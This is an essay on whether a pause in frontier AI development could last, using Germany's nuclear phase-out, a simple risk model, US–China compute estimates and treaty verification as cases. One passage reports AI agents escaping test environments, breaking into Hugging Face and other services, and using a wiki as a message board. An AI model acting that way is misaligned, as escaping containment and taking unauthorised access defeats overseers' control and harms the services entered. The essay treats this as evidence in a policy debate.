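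People disagree about how hard it would be to restart the reactors. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers, including two who had run Emsland, wrote to Merz that the recently closed reactors could technically run again (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). They argued that the expertise still exists because plants of German or similar design are operating or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. They relied on a study in which the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia concluded that up to 14 reactors could return, at a cost low enough to attract investors without subsidies.

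The managers' own conditions make this look optimistic. They want the government to suspend dismantling, amend the nuclear law, cut back permit procedures and create incentives to invest. They also concede that the plants' operators "have no interest" in restarting them under present conditions. The study assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027. Yet a government report in late November 2026 covered how operators will pay for dismantling and found that they can meet their obligations for the next three financial years, according to the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026). *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German news site news.de, accepts that much is technically possible but argues that a restart would cost more than it brings.

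Restarts elsewhere suggest that bringing back a closed reactor depends on the plant's condition and whether someone will pay. Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019 and is due to restart in late 2027. Google has a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, planned for 2029. Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima but kept many of them intact, and they produced 94.7 TWh in 2025. Germany's halt began in the same month as Japan's crisis, and its decision to withdraw the right to operate and then dismantle the reactors explains much of the large difference in outcome.

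### Which kind would bind a country that stopped AI work

This physical obstacle would be small for a country that stopped developing frontier AI. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who keeps a copy can run it again on suitable chips. Researchers would still know how they built it. Data centres that kept running existing models during a ban could start training new ones soon after it ended.

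Delay would still do some damage. Chips become outdated within a few years, and researchers might emigrate to countries where the work continued. A country that restarted after five years could be well behind, and would have to buy new hardware and win people back. That would be expensive, but with money and access to foreign chips, the country could recover faster than Germany could rebuild a dismantled reactor.

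An AI halt would therefore hold mainly for political reasons, such as a law, a coalition that refuses to repeal it, or public fear of an accident. This weakens the German case as support for Matthew Barnett's worry that a brief pause would become permanent, since the eight reactors that never restarted after the 2011 moratorium soon lost their right to operate, and dismantling began later. People who want a halt to last would have to defend the law at every election against companies that still had most of what they needed to start again, or persuade the government to remove the chips as well.

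## Stopping alone and stopping together: what carries over to AI

Even an AI halt that survived every election would stop work in only one country. How much it achieved would depend on where the harm from AI falls.

A reactor accident does its worst damage near the plant, so Germany got most of the safety it wanted by closing its own reactors, without asking other countries to close theirs. Some risk remained from reactors abroad. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Bavaria in 1986, and the Swiss plant at Leibstadt is just across the Rhine from Germany.

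AI can also do local harm. A government that keeps AI out of its courts protects its own defendants, whatever other countries do. But people who call for a halt mostly fear catastrophes, and those could start with a system built anywhere. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a parks app in New South Wales, Australia. None of this was a catastrophe, but a German ban on AI development would not have stopped the agents from using the German wiki.

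### How much a halt would cut the risk

A simple model shows why it matters who stops. Let *s* be the stopping countries' share of the world's frontier AI work, and let *d* be displacement, the fraction of the stopped work that others take up. If risk is proportional to the amount of frontier work, world risk falls by a fraction *s*(1 − *d*). The numbers below are invented.

| Who stops | *s* | *d* | Cut in world risk |
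|---|---|---|---|
| A small developer alone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2% |
| The leader alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35% |
| The main powers together | 0.95 | 0.2 | 76% |

A country that stops can cut the risk by no more than its own share, so the small developer could cut it by at most 10%, even if nobody took up its work. Others would have to take up 97% of the leader's work before the leader's halt did as little good as the small developer's.

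An agreement covers more of the work and leaves fewer places for it to move. In this example, the second effect, lower displacement, matters more. If the main powers stopped together but displacement stayed at 0.5, the cut would be 47.5%. If the leader stopped alone and displacement fell to 0.2, the cut would be 56%.

The assumption that risk is proportional to work could easily be wrong. If the work moved to less careful developers, risk could rise even as total work fell. And if a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a 35% cut in work might only delay it.

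### Why a US halt would differ from a small country's

The United States is the obvious candidate for the leader in this model. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which compares Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia with an American one. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the Huawei site could use, and chip sales to estimate what chips were inside. They put its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

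Horinger is one of China's largest sites, though two others may match or slightly exceed it. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute, or computing capacity, as China. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates roughly seven times as much. Either ratio would give the United States nearly 90% of the two countries' combined compute, so an *s* of 0.7 may be too low for the United States.

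The lead in actual models is much shorter, six to nine months by Wang's estimate. If American work stopped, how much of it China would replace depends partly on how China has stayed so close. Parrack warns that China could close much of the American lead by stealing models or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese companies rely heavily on such copying, an American halt would slow them too, and they would replace little of the stopped work. If they can advance on their own, they could catch up within a year and carry on.

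Parrack thinks the United States could slow its AI development unilaterally, whatever other countries do, without falling behind. The proposal is to slow research, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while people go on using AI. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, the American laboratory could cut its research compute by about 70% and still keep up. Parrack simply assumes that a slower pace would be safer, and the argument concerns a slowdown, which carries less risk of falling behind than a halt.

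Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, think an American halt might be enough at first if the US lead is large. It would allow time for negotiations and show that the United States takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, they think China has to stop at the same time. In either case, they don't expect an American halt alone to last, because other countries would eventually catch up. With a lead of six to nine months, diplomats would have to negotiate quickly.

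### Would a lasting pause need a world government?

Matthew Barnett was sceptical in 2023 that a long pause could survive in a world of competing states. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* he gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a short pause, for which his example is the German moratorium of 2011. Or they could add rules until development became impractical, as he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States.

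Barnett expected a short AI pause to be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, and governments could become afraid to end the pause because AI's abilities might then jump suddenly.

But Barnett doubted that such a pause could hold everywhere, and compared the problem to tax havens. Most governments would like to tax capital at a high rate, yet any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the rest. The rewards for breaking an AI pause could be far greater. Developing AI would also get cheaper. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing needed about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, the same result would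 cost at least 100,000 times less. Governments would then have to watch small groups of researchers as well as large companies. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger replied that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually doesn't move abroad. A country can become a tax haven with little more than a new law, but to become an AI haven it would need chips, capital and skilled people. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so few companies would have to cooperate. He added that ordinary regulation had stalled American nuclear power for decades without a police state.

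The nuclear record supports only part of this. Reactor construction continued elsewhere, mainly in China and Russia. A Chinese reactor that began producing power in 2021 is based on a German demonstration reactor that ran from 1967 to 1988. Heninger cites it as a sign of how little reactor design has advanced since regulation took hold, but it also shows that one country can adopt a technology another has abandoned. He accepts that copying is harder to prevent than innovation. A ban on frontier AI would therefore work better if the dangerous systems still required new discoveries than if developers could build them by using more chips with known methods.

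Heninger and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Heninger's historical examples cover pauses of about 50 years, and he notes that Barnett thought ordinary regulation might pause AI research for that long. They differ mainly about much longer pauses.

Some of Barnett's and Heninger's premises are now out of date. Barnett wrote that the case for catastrophe lacked firm evidence from real AI systems, and he pointed to GPT-4's good behaviour. The escape of OpenAI's agents is such evidence, although it falls far short of showing that a catastrophe is likely. Heninger doubted that politicians could tell AI's economic promises from the hype around other technologies. That doubt is hard to maintain now that prime ministers question the heads of AI laboratories about the pace of research.

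Barnett's cost figure needs updating as well. He thought that training human-level AI might eventually take only 10^24 calculations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The Horinger site could perform that many in under two hours at the rated speed given in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Developers still build much larger sites, which suggests that frontier work needs far more computation than his long-run minimum and that monitoring big data centres would detect most of it for now.

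Heninger's point about the supply chain has held up better. Huawei makes AI chips, but Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of a scarce type of memory, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That gap depends on US export controls, which would have to stay in place during a halt.

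His argument about clusters looks weaker now that AI does part of the research. A community of engineers is hard to move, but a thief can copy a model that does some of their work.

### Twenty-one years, or a few days

Germany closed its last nuclear power plants 21 years after passing its first phase-out law. Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025 that many experts expected AI to outperform humans at most cognitive tasks within a few years. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI capable of improving itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even if such AI arrives ten years later than forecast, a phase-out at the German pace would finish too late.

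But Germany's phase-out was slow on purpose, since the 2002 law gave owners time to recover their investments. When the government wanted to move quickly in March 2011, eight reactors were out of service within days, though some were already idle. A company can stop training an AI model even faster because chips, unlike reactors, don't need months of cooling after they are shut down.

The authorities could act that quickly in 2011 because they already licensed and inspected every reactor, and only four companies ran them. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare for AI in a similar way by building an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous work. They expect an emergency pause to last months or years while governments set up a more durable arrangement. Negotiators on AI would have far more to do in that time than Germany did, because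 Germany could return to its 2002 law.

### What a joint halt would need

In a coordinated slowdown, each country limits AI development on condition that the others do too, so each has to know whether the others are complying. Germany did not have this problem, because its nuclear exit did not depend on what France did.

Verification is hard for AI because the same chips can run a permitted service or train a forbidden model. Hatz describes sceptics who point out that software changes quickly and is easy to hide, and others who think the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Unlike uranium, however, chips give off no radiation, and controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model.

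In the Horinger study, satellite images revealed cooling towers, water vapour and moving fans, enough to identify the buildings that were probably running AI chips. But the estimate of the site's capacity ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and no photograph could show what the chips were computing. Barnett and Scher list ways to find out more, including monitoring power use, restricting the connections between chips, and sending inspectors to check the logs. As algorithms improve and dangerous work needs fewer chips, inspectors would have to cover smaller and smaller sites, which worried Barnett in 2023.

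Enforcing an agreement requires having a response ready when a country cheats. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them, as Heninger concedes. Barnett and Scher suggest penalties such as sanctions, and shared benefits such as access to AI models to give countries a reason to stay in the agreement. They also want to know each country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to build chips or a data centre in secret, because the others would have to respond within that time.

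Rivals must also find the terms acceptable. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, according to work that Hatz reviews. China could see a freeze on AI at present levels the same way, since it would leave the United States with seven to nine times as much compute as China. Parrack thinks the United States can accept a slowdown because it would keep this advantage, but China might refuse to join for the same reason. If the agreement let China catch up first, the United States would probably refuse.

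### Efforts at coordination in late 2026

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is the most prominent attempt at an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what he wants to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People would have to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The compact is a plan for common safety standards more than a coordinated slowdown, because it would not limit how much frontier AI anyone builds.

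National action could still help prepare for an international agreement, because inspectors and incident reports would help with verification. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government nevertheless wants an international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Burnham faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

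The United States and China have agreed on less. President Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Neither point limits the development of new models.

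The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, goes further, though only for one country. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That delay is at least twice the American lead over Chinese laboratories.

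Companies might slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves, but competition law makes that risky. Parrack notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for a slower pace. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A statute that set the pace for American AI companies, as the 2002 law did for Germany's nuclear companies, would probably avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with one another.
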